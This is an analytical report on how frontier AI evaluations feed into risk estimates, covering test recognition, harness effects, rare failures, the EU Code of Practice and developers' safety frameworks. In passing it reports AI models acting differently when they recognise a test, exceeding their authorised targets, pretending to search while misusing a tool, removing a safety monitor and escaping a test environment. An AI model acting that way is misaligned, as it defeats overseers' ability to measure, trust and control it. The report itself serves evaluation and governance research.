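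Extra compute raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared scores on five benchmarks under the usual compute limits and under much larger ones. Scores rose by about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but by only 0.3 points on a coding benchmark and a medical one. Results also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems. AISI suggests that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. If so, analysts have more reason to doubt a low score on a hacking test than a low score on medical questions.

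### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, reports a similar rise across Anthropic's models, from 1–3% in earlier ones to 10–15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

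A fall in spontaneous remarks about testing does not necessarily mean that models recognise tests less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) reports AISI's results for two later Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned testing in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%. But when AISI asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The question may have prompted some of this recognition, so the 45.5% figure does not measure how often Opus 4.6 had noticed at the time.

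Most tests are easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It usually recognised tests by their format, such as an exam-style question. The model's own reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of such tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

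It is less settled whether models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers. When the researchers told the models that each prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias fell in almost all of them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes an experiment in which researchers weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then made fewer remarks about being tested and misbehaved more. However, Donnelly and colleagues also cite work by Knecht and colleagues, who added such remarks to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers.

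These findings are compatible, because removing a remark from a model's reasoning may not remove the recognition behind it, while a note in the prompt gives the model information it may not have suspected. Open-weight models may also differ from Claude. The effect can also make a model look less safe. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model that detects a test may comply more readily with harmful requests because the consequences seem unreal, in which case test results would overstate the risk.

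A simple worst case shows when this matters for a risk estimate. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in ordinary use. Then:

true rate = observed rate ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test, a 1% misbehaviour rate in testing implies a true rate of 1.8% when the model recognises 45.5% of tests. That difference would matter little in most risk models. If the model recognises 98.9% of tests, the implied rate is 91%. This is far too pessimistic for current models, because a model that can identify a test transcript when asked does not necessarily consider whether it is being tested while it works. But without separate evidence of how much recognition changes behaviour, a test that a model nearly always recognises sets almost no upper limit on misbehaviour.

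### When the tested system is not the released one

Developers keep training a model while outsiders test it. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A risk model updated with the first version's results would have been out of date by the time AISI finished testing the second.

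The software around the model can also differ between evaluation and deployment. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped older moves once the record grew long. The score was 38.3% with the memory settings OpenAI uses in its own products. OpenAI benefits from a higher figure, but the organisation behind the benchmark found a similar effect for the next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's memory features at the same reasoning setting.

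ARC Prize reports both figures because the standard harness allows fair comparisons between companies. For a risk model, the higher figure is usually the relevant one, since a fraudster would use the product and its memory features.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that testers who have only the commercial version may mistake its guardrails for a lack of ability. Testing with the safeguards off can instead overstate what customers can get from the model, as OpenAI's comparison with the standard ChatGPT software showed after the Hugging Face breach. Results without safeguards describe the abilities a thief would get by stealing the weights. To describe an ordinary customer, the risk model needs the extra step that Murray and colleagues suggested for getting past safeguards.

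Tests of agents often replace real tools with simulated ones, because an unreleased model could do damage with real tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that screened customer service agents this way. The simulation caught faulty tool calls but left side effects and the behaviour of the real systems untested. Williams and colleagues measured how much differences between simulated and real environments can distort a forecast. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of their largest errors to these differences, and calculated that with a perfect match the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

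### What a model tends to do

One success is enough to show that an AI model can do something, but evaluators cannot rule out a behavior, however many test runs pass without it. This makes it much harder to put an upper bound on the probability of any step in a risk model that depends on the AI model's tendencies.

When a model misbehaves in none of n independent test cases, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test that sets a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0%. If the test had 1,000 cases, a result of zero would still be compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million similar tasks. The limit also applies only to situations like those in the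 test, not to other misconduct, such as an Astra agent removing a safety monitor.

In the fraud chain, this problem arises at the step where the model agrees to help. If the model refuses all 300 disguised scam requests in a test, its true rate of agreeing could still be 1%. At that rate, a scammer who made 50 independent requests would have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ chance, or about 40%, of succeeding at least once. The risk model needs the chance per scammer, which the test leaves anywhere between 0% and about 40%.

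Even large tests can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one, but a product with a billion conversations would produce about 100. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) makes the general point that a failure can be absent from the test sample and still be expected in deployment, because the deployment sample is so much larger.

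Researchers can estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by counting failures in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolates to a larger number of prompts. Its experiments cover deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but assume that users keep sending the same kinds of prompt. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates the chance of a rare failure on one fixed input. Both methods could make an estimate in a risk model more precise, but neither helps with failures that arise only in situations the testers did not think to include.

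### Margins, access and repeated tests

The simplest remedy is a safety margin, such as the buffer Karnofsky proposes. By AISI's figures, a margin of a few months would not cover the gap left by a low-budget test. Going from a 2-hour to a 14-hour horizon takes 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the 4.7 months per doubling that AISI measured with the smaller limit. Nobody has shown that any particular margin is large enough, and the harness comparisons suggest that different tests need different margins.

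Better elicitation reduces the margin needed, and it can be cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the token limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million, and a run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would therefore cost roughly $3,600. AISI now recommends reporting scores at several limits, so that readers can see whether performance was still rising when the test stopped. A score that was still rising is a lower bound, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish it as one, together with the test conditions.

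The elicitation effort should also match the attacker in the risk model, since an amateur with $1,000 and a state agency call for quite different tests. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to scale its elicitation to the resources of the relevant threat actors, but notes that the developer could say more about what those resources are.

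Outside testers can find what a developer missed if they have enough time and access. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, ranging from sending prompts and reading answers to examining a model's internal workings and training modified versions of it. They argue that deeper access would uncover more hidden abilities, though it would carry some risk of leaks and take some staff time. The case for deeper access is strongest for elicitation, since testers with a version that does not refuse can tell whether a model is unwilling or unable to do a task.

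Access to a model's internals is a less reliable answer to evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished tests from ordinary conversations, though the models rarely mentioned the difference. But Donnelly and colleagues built a model that signals when it recognises a test, and none of the three families of detection methods they tried could reliably predict the signal from the model's internal activity. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on testing so often. A declined assessment should count as missing data and leave a risk model's estimate unchanged.

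OpenAI's simulation method addresses both unrealistic tests and models' ability to recognise tests. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. In these simulations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases where a comparison was possible, compared with 54% for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming nothing would change, partly because many rates had barely moved.

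For a risk model, the most useful part of the method is that OpenAI repeats the measurement after release, which shows how wrong the forecast was. Outsiders can apply a rougher version to public conversations. For the three models that Williams and colleagues compared, forecasts from public conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. A developer could use errors like these to set a margin for its next model. If its past forecasts were usually within a factor of five, it could multiply its next estimate by five, though that margin would not have prepared it for the calculator trick.

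## What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to include safety margins when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margins must allow for weak elicitation and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The companies must also write scenarios, run evaluations, model and estimate the risks, and track incidents. These requirements cover most of an explicit link between risk models and evaluation results, but it is doubtful whether they include mapping a test result to a step in a risk scenario.

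The Code supplements the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to those models, but gives little detail on how. Independent experts drafted the Code to provide that detail. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, while Meta announced that it would not.

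The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Automated AI research comes under loss of control. Signatories describe their general method in a Framework and their findings on each model in a Model Report, and send both to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them.

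### The measures and the parts of the link

| Measure | What signatories must do | Part of the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 Scenarios | Develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk | Step |
| 3.1 Model-independent information | Gather evidence such as incident data, forecasts and expert interviews | Indicator |
| 3.2 Evaluations | Test the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as its access to tools) or effects | Indicator |
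| 3.3 Risk modelling | Specify pathways to harm, using the scenarios and the evidence | Step, and perhaps mapping |
| 3.4 Estimation | Estimate "the probability and severity of harm" | The output of a mapping |
| 3.5 Post-market monitoring | Keep gathering evidence once the model is on the market | Indicator |
| 4.1 Acceptance criteria | Define measurable tiers of risk and justify them | Coarse mapping |
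| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Justify the release and list what would undo the justification | Part of an update rule |
| 7.3 Documentation | Give the AI Office the results, assumptions and uncertainties | Record of the other parts |
| 7.6 Report updates | Revise the Model Report when its justification is "materially undermined" | Part of an update rule |
| Commitment 9, serious incidents | Track, investigate and report them | Indicator |

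The Code gives the least detail about steps. Measure 2.2 is a single sentence, and it requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate". A signatory could describe a criminal who uses a model to write ransomware without dividing the attack into steps, whereas SaferAI used nine. A benchmark score could then not be linked to a particular step.

The rules for indicators are much more detailed. Evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the scenario, which ties the test to a particular part of the risk model. They must also give the model tools and supporting software like those it will have in use, which would rule out a harness that discards the model's memory if the product keeps it. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, far longer than AISI and Apollo Research had with Claude Sonnet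 4.5.

### Whether the Code requires a mapping

On its most natural reading, the EU Code of Practice does not require a quantitative link between evaluation results and risk estimates. Risk modelling under Measure 3.3 must "take into account" evaluation results, but the measure has no rule for how much a result should count. Estimates under Measure 3.4 "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and one of the Code's examples is a score of "moderate". Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define their risk tiers by capability, and adding risk estimates is optional.

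The fraud chain is far too small to be a systemic risk, but it shows how much freedom this leaves signatories. A pass on the deception test raised the expected successes from 5.0 to 7.9 per 100 attempts. A signatory could call the risk "moderate" both before and after the test, and discussing the result would count as taking it into account. Readers comparing the two reports could not tell that the estimate had risen by more than half.

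Measure 4.1 also sets a stricter requirement, that signatories justify how their tiers ensure that each risk is acceptable. This justification needs some argument linking capability to harm, so it is a kind of qualitative mapping between the two. But because it covers a whole tier, it might explain why a model below the tier is safe enough without showing how the chance of, say, lateral movement in a network changes with a model's score.

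Evaluations must also have external validity, which the glossary explains as being "suitably calibrated for results to be used as a proxy for model behaviour" outside the test. This covers about half of the mapping from evaluation results to risk. For the virology benchmarks, it would require evidence that a high score predicts good advice in real conversations, but not evidence of how many novices could then grow a virus, a step where the Active Site trial found a wide gap.

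The best argument that the Code does require a mapping is that it calls for both risk modelling and risk estimation to be "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond what companies generally accept as best practice. SaferAI's cyber models already use a published procedure to convert benchmark scores into probabilities for the steps of an attack, so a company that assessed cyberattacks using only a verbal scale would arguably fall short. Signatories must also keep a justification of the methods they chose and show it to the AI Office on request.

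But the field has no agreed state of the art, and a company could cite Murray and colleagues' warning about their exact numbers. The AI Office could settle whether companies must use a rule, because signatories must interpret the chapter in line with its guidance. Until it does, the text requires companies to explain how their evidence supports their estimates, but lets them choose whether to do so with a rule.

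The Code has one rule for drawing a conclusion about risk from benchmark scores, and it exempts companies from using outside evaluators. It applies when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different scenario, the model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and the company knows of no other reason to think the risk has materially grown. The rule is much weaker when the benchmarks are saturated, because a much stronger model can score the same as the old one. The decision would then depend on the company's own judgement about scenarios and other differences.

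### When a Model Report has to change

Measures 7.2 and 7.6 together look like a rule for when a company must update its Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the company to list in the report, before release, the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" in which its justification for release would no longer hold. If any of those conditions comes about, Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report.

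Measure 7.6 adds other grounds for an update, including material changes in the model's abilities or use, serious incidents or near misses involving it or a similar model, and developments that undermine its evaluations. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted similar events to trigger revisions to a risk model. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. For each update, they must repeat the full assessment, apart from any parts that are still appropriate. If the company itself is changing the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

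This specifies when to look again. How far the estimate should then move depends on how the company words its conditions. For the fraud chain, it could write either of these:

- The justification fails if the model becomes materially better at deception.
- The justification fails if the model passes the deception test, because expected successes would then exceed the limit of 7 per 100 attempts.

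Both fit the wording of Measure 7.2, but only the second would let the AI Office check from one test result whether the company should have acted. Under the first, it would have to argue about what "materially" means. The two measures therefore form a full update rule only if the company also supplies a mapping.

The Code sets stricter deadlines for serious incidents. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. If the Hugging Face break-in counted as a serious breach, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July 2026, five days after it connected its model to the break-in. Reports must cover the chain of events, any safeguards that failed, and, as the information becomes available, root causes and connected patterns such as near misses. A nuclear analyst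 would start with the same facts and calculate how close the incident came to something worse, but the Code does not require that calculation.

All of these deadlines run from the date the company becomes aware of the problem. Anthropic, for example, became aware of its January incident in August. A company that searches its records less thoroughly will therefore have fewer reasons to update its Model Report.

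### Who gets to see the reasoning

The AI Office receives each Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. The report must include all evaluation results that bear on the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when evaluators have fully drawn out the model's abilities. This comparison would provide the evidence for adding safeguards to SaferAI's formula, which had no term for them. A skilled regulator could use the report to construct a mapping that the company had left out.

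The public gets much less. Companies must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove sensitive commercial information. CSET argues that this significantly reduces outside scrutiny. (What companies choose to publish is another matter.)

Two American state laws rely more on publication than the Code does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but sets no numerical probability beyond requiring the risk to be "foreseeable and material". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on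 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. Neither law requires a company to estimate probability and severity as Measure 3.4 does, or to publish a mapping. Californians can read a company's thresholds but may lack the evidence to judge them. In Europe, the regulator has that evidence but the public mostly does not.

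### Capability tiers and limits on harm

The Code requires tiers based on capability, which favours one side of an earlier debate over whether to set thresholds by capability or by risk. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled but capability thresholds easier to evaluate reliably. A risk threshold might, for example, prohibit an AI system from raising the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

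The argument for risk thresholds is that people care about harm, and capability is only one of its causes. About 290 frauds succeed if scammers make 10,000 attempts with a model that fails the deception test, compared with about 8 if they make 100 attempts with one that passes. A capability threshold at this test would restrict the second model, even though it does less damage. A risk threshold would also reflect better spam filters and bank checks, so a company would have a reason to help pay for them.

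The case for capability thresholds is that risk estimates are easy to manipulate. Suppose the limit is 7 successful frauds per 100 attempts. If the analysts' prior that the model was capable is 20%, the estimate after the model passes the test is 7.9, which is over the limit. With a prior of 15%, the same pass gives 6.8, and the company may release the model. The test cannot show which prior was right, and the company that wants to release the model chooses the prior. An outsider with access can at least rerun the test and see whether the model passes. For the worst harms, there is far more room for choice, as the two invented estimates for the Hugging Face breach showed.

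Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend a compromise in which companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk thresholds could play a more direct part as estimates become more reliable. The Berkeley team's later proposal for cyber risk offers a way to get from risk thresholds to capability thresholds, by working back through a network from a limit on harm. The Code requires tiers to be measurable, which is an improvement on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", but a company can measure a capability precisely without knowing how much harm it implies.

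The Code allows this compromise but does not require it. Signatories do not have to set a limit on harm and derive their tiers from it. CSET notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but sees some protection in the requirement to define this in advance, because it stops them from loosening the definition just before a release. This protection is only partial, because signatories may revise their Framework if they explain the change in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

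Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. If the AI Office set even one rough limit for each of the four risks, companies could keep using capability tests for everyday decisions, but they would have to show how their tiers kept each risk below its limit. This would probably do more to produce explicit mappings from capability tiers to risk than any stricter wording about risk modelling.

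### The AI Office since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, request access to a model, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover, and have a model withdrawn. The European Commission (2026) says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers when these are not enough. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

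The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and mitigate that risk. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies across the US, Europe and Asia received requests.

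The AI Office then turned to the summer's breaches. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, convened the Scientific Panel on 9 October. The panel's 60 independent experts support enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, following the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety, external evaluation and how they monitor use of their models.

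On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which took place in Europe. The companies had been reporting incidents, she said, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

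Her complaint exposes a weakness in Commitment 9, which requires a report on each serious incident but doesn't require regular totals or a count of the test runs in which an incident could have happened. Without that count, even a complete total would be hard to interpret, as Anthropic's two very different incident rates showed.

The questions that Virkkunen described concern testing, monitoring and incidents, which are all indicators. The AI Office could also ask how the breaches changed each company's risk estimates, since Measure 7.6 makes a serious incident a ground for updating the Model Report. It may already have done so. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not give details of what companies had handed over, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

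People disagree about whether the Act covers the breaches, because they happened during testing. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, specialists doubt that it does, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules leave Europeans unprotected at this stage.

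Despite the exemption, the Code commits signatories to tracking serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted this duty when they signed, but the AI Office can fine them only for breaking the Act. If the specialists are right, the AI Office has the least power to demand an updated risk estimate for the pathway with the most real incidents, in which an agent escapes from a test.

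Staffing also limits what the AI Office can do with the evidence. The New Indian Express reports that the office employs around 125 people and that US export controls delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos by months. In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who led the drafting had supported a team of 200 to implement the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. They also warned that at the AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". Several of the grounds for updating in Measure 7.6, such as a better evaluation method or an incident with a similar model, first appear outside the company. If the AI Office weren't watching for them, it would have to rely on the company to notice.

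## How often developers' documents make the link

The AI Office can read a developer's full assessment, but everyone else has to rely on two kinds of public document. A safety framework sets out a company's general policy on dangerous capabilities, and a model report, also called a system card or model card, describes the tests the company ran on a particular model. Researchers have scored both kinds since 2025. None of the studies below counts explicit links, so there is no figure for how many documents contain all four parts. The studies do score items similar to the individual parts, and the scores show which parts are usually missing.

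### What twelve frameworks promise

The most detailed scoring is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) produced for SaferAI. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the matter, and 50% if it covers the matter moderately but leaves important gaps. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

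Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Six more companies had promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish a framework but had not done so. Counting them as zeros would lower the median to 13.5%.

These totals include many things unrelated to risk models, such as committee membership. A few individual criteria are more informative about the link.

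| Part of the link | Nearest criterion | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Step | The company models how a risk could turn into harm | Meta 41%, xAI 31%, the rest 4% to 29% |
| Indicator | It sets numerical thresholds for its key risk indicators | Eight of twelve at 10% or below |
| Indicator outside the laboratory | It monitors changes in risk that come from elsewhere, such as attackers' abilities | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25%, the other ten at 10% or below |
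| Mapping | It justifies that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the risk tolerable | Google DeepMind 50%, OpenAI and Meta 25%, six at 10% or below |
| Update rule | It feeds the results of red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own system) into its risk models | All twelve at 10% or below |

The mapping criterion measures this link only loosely. It assesses whether a company has set its threshold at a safe level, and a company could meet it with a good argument, without any rule for converting a score into a probability. Even if companies had such rules, they would have little to compare the results with, because no company expresses its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models.

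Meta's framework comes close to making the link. One outcome Meta wants to prevent is the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. In its scenario, the attacker chains together several techniques, including getting into the network, finding sensitive data, gaining administrator rights, moving between machines and copying the data out. Meta also names a measurable capability that would enable the scenario, reliably solving complex hacking puzzles at a professional level. But it does not say how much a professional-level score raises the probability of any of the techniques, the same question on which SaferAI's cyber experts split between 38% and 70% or more. A single indicator for the whole chain also doesn't show whether a model is good at breaking in or at moving around afterwards.

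xAI went further on steps. It published five concrete stages of a biological or chemical attack, which Stelling and colleagues consider the leading practice in the industry. But xAI's draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds, and the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which it had released the month before, already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber tests.

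Other companies have parts of a mapping without the steps. Cohere scored lowest overall but highest on prioritizing the most severe and probable risks, because it rates the likelihood and severity of harms on a scale from low to very high. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but does not seem to apply the formula to scenarios. A company that copied the best competitor's provision on every criterion would score 54% overall. The paper's summary gives 51%, apparently because it used OpenAI's own score of 28% for risk analysis instead of the 39% that combining the best provisions gives. With either figure, risk analysis has the lowest score of the four areas, so companies can learn less from each other about thresholds and tolerances than about governance, for instance.

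The scoring covers what companies promise, and a company may do better in private or publicly break its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company can also score well for defining a threshold that is far too high, because SaferAI scores whether a process exists, not whether it is any good. The criteria are SaferAI's own, drawn from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the scoring. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The criteria describe an ideal that no AI company has had decades to reach, so low scores are unsurprising.

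Restricting the study to frameworks makes the comparison fairer but could miss links that companies publish elsewhere. It also affects the rankings. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in the study, while AI Lab Watch, which considered a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The other obvious place to look for a mapping is the model report.

### After the frameworks changed

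Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since the scoring. Anthropic's 34% is for a version from May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026. METR's list of policies includes a third version of Google DeepMind's framework. The company's announcement of that version, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), has an update dated 17 April 2026.

The best later evidence is the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies got a D− or an F. The institute took its indicators and some of its evidence for this area from SaferAI, but its own panel did the grading.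 The grades are therefore a second opinion on the same questions, but they are not independent of SaferAI's results.

The institute concludes that companies have published fuller frameworks, but that these still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. It recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and gives similar advice to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. At xAI, it found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. The fuller frameworks do not seem to supply the missing mappings.

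The overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) are a poor guide to how often developers' documents link risk models to evaluation results and risk indicators. In the winter edition, which used evidence up to 8 November 2025, only one of the 37 indicators covers whether companies turn their risk tolerances into measurable thresholds. Another covers whether they endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Between the two editions, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C and Meta rose from a D to a D+, but such changes could come from almost anything the panel considered.

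Five of the nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answered the institute's survey. Mistral, which finished last, did not. It told the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit its approach, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The objection is fair for some of the indicators, since a company that publishes its models' weights manages risk differently from one that can switch off a user's access. But it is a weak objection to the request for a link, because a company that cannot withdraw a model after release has more reason to estimate the risk beforehand.

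Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk their model adds to what competitors' models already pose, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* documents. This makes an update rule harder to write, because the baseline changes whenever a competitor releases a model.

In the fraud chain, scammers making 100 attempts succeed on average 15 times with a model capable of sustained deception and 2.5 times with one that is not, so the first capable model on the market adds 12.5 frauds. A company that releases a second one can correctly report an increase of about zero. But if two companies are both about to release capable models, and each counts the other's as already available, both will report zero and neither document will include the 12.5 extra frauds. A company could avoid this by publishing the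 total risk alongside the increase and naming the models in its baseline.

### What model reports leave out

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the chemical and biological risk sections of three model reports from that spring with STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped to write. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered the objections before settling the scores.

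Of the 23 criteria in the summary, eight were fully met by at least one of the three reports, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met at all. The unmet criteria include giving an example question, fully describing how testers elicited the model's best performance, and stating "falsification" conditions, the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Such conditions are very close to an update rule. The researchers chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so most others probably did no better.

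Two examples from Reed and colleagues show how a missing detail can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using a version with one correct answer per question. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Any mapping from scores to risk that used the easier version would have given the two models the same risk.

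Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic published a threshold for each of its tests, but it did not explain how to combine the results. Suppose that a developer ran two independent tests for the fraud chain, each as reliable as the original, and the model passed one and failed the other. The analysts began with a 20% probability that the model is capable, or odds of 1 to 4. The pass multiplies the odds by 3 and the fail divides them by 7, which lowers the probability to 9.7%. A reader who treated any crossed threshold as a warning would instead conclude that the risk had risen. Readers can't tell from the results and thresholds alone which interpretation the developer uses.

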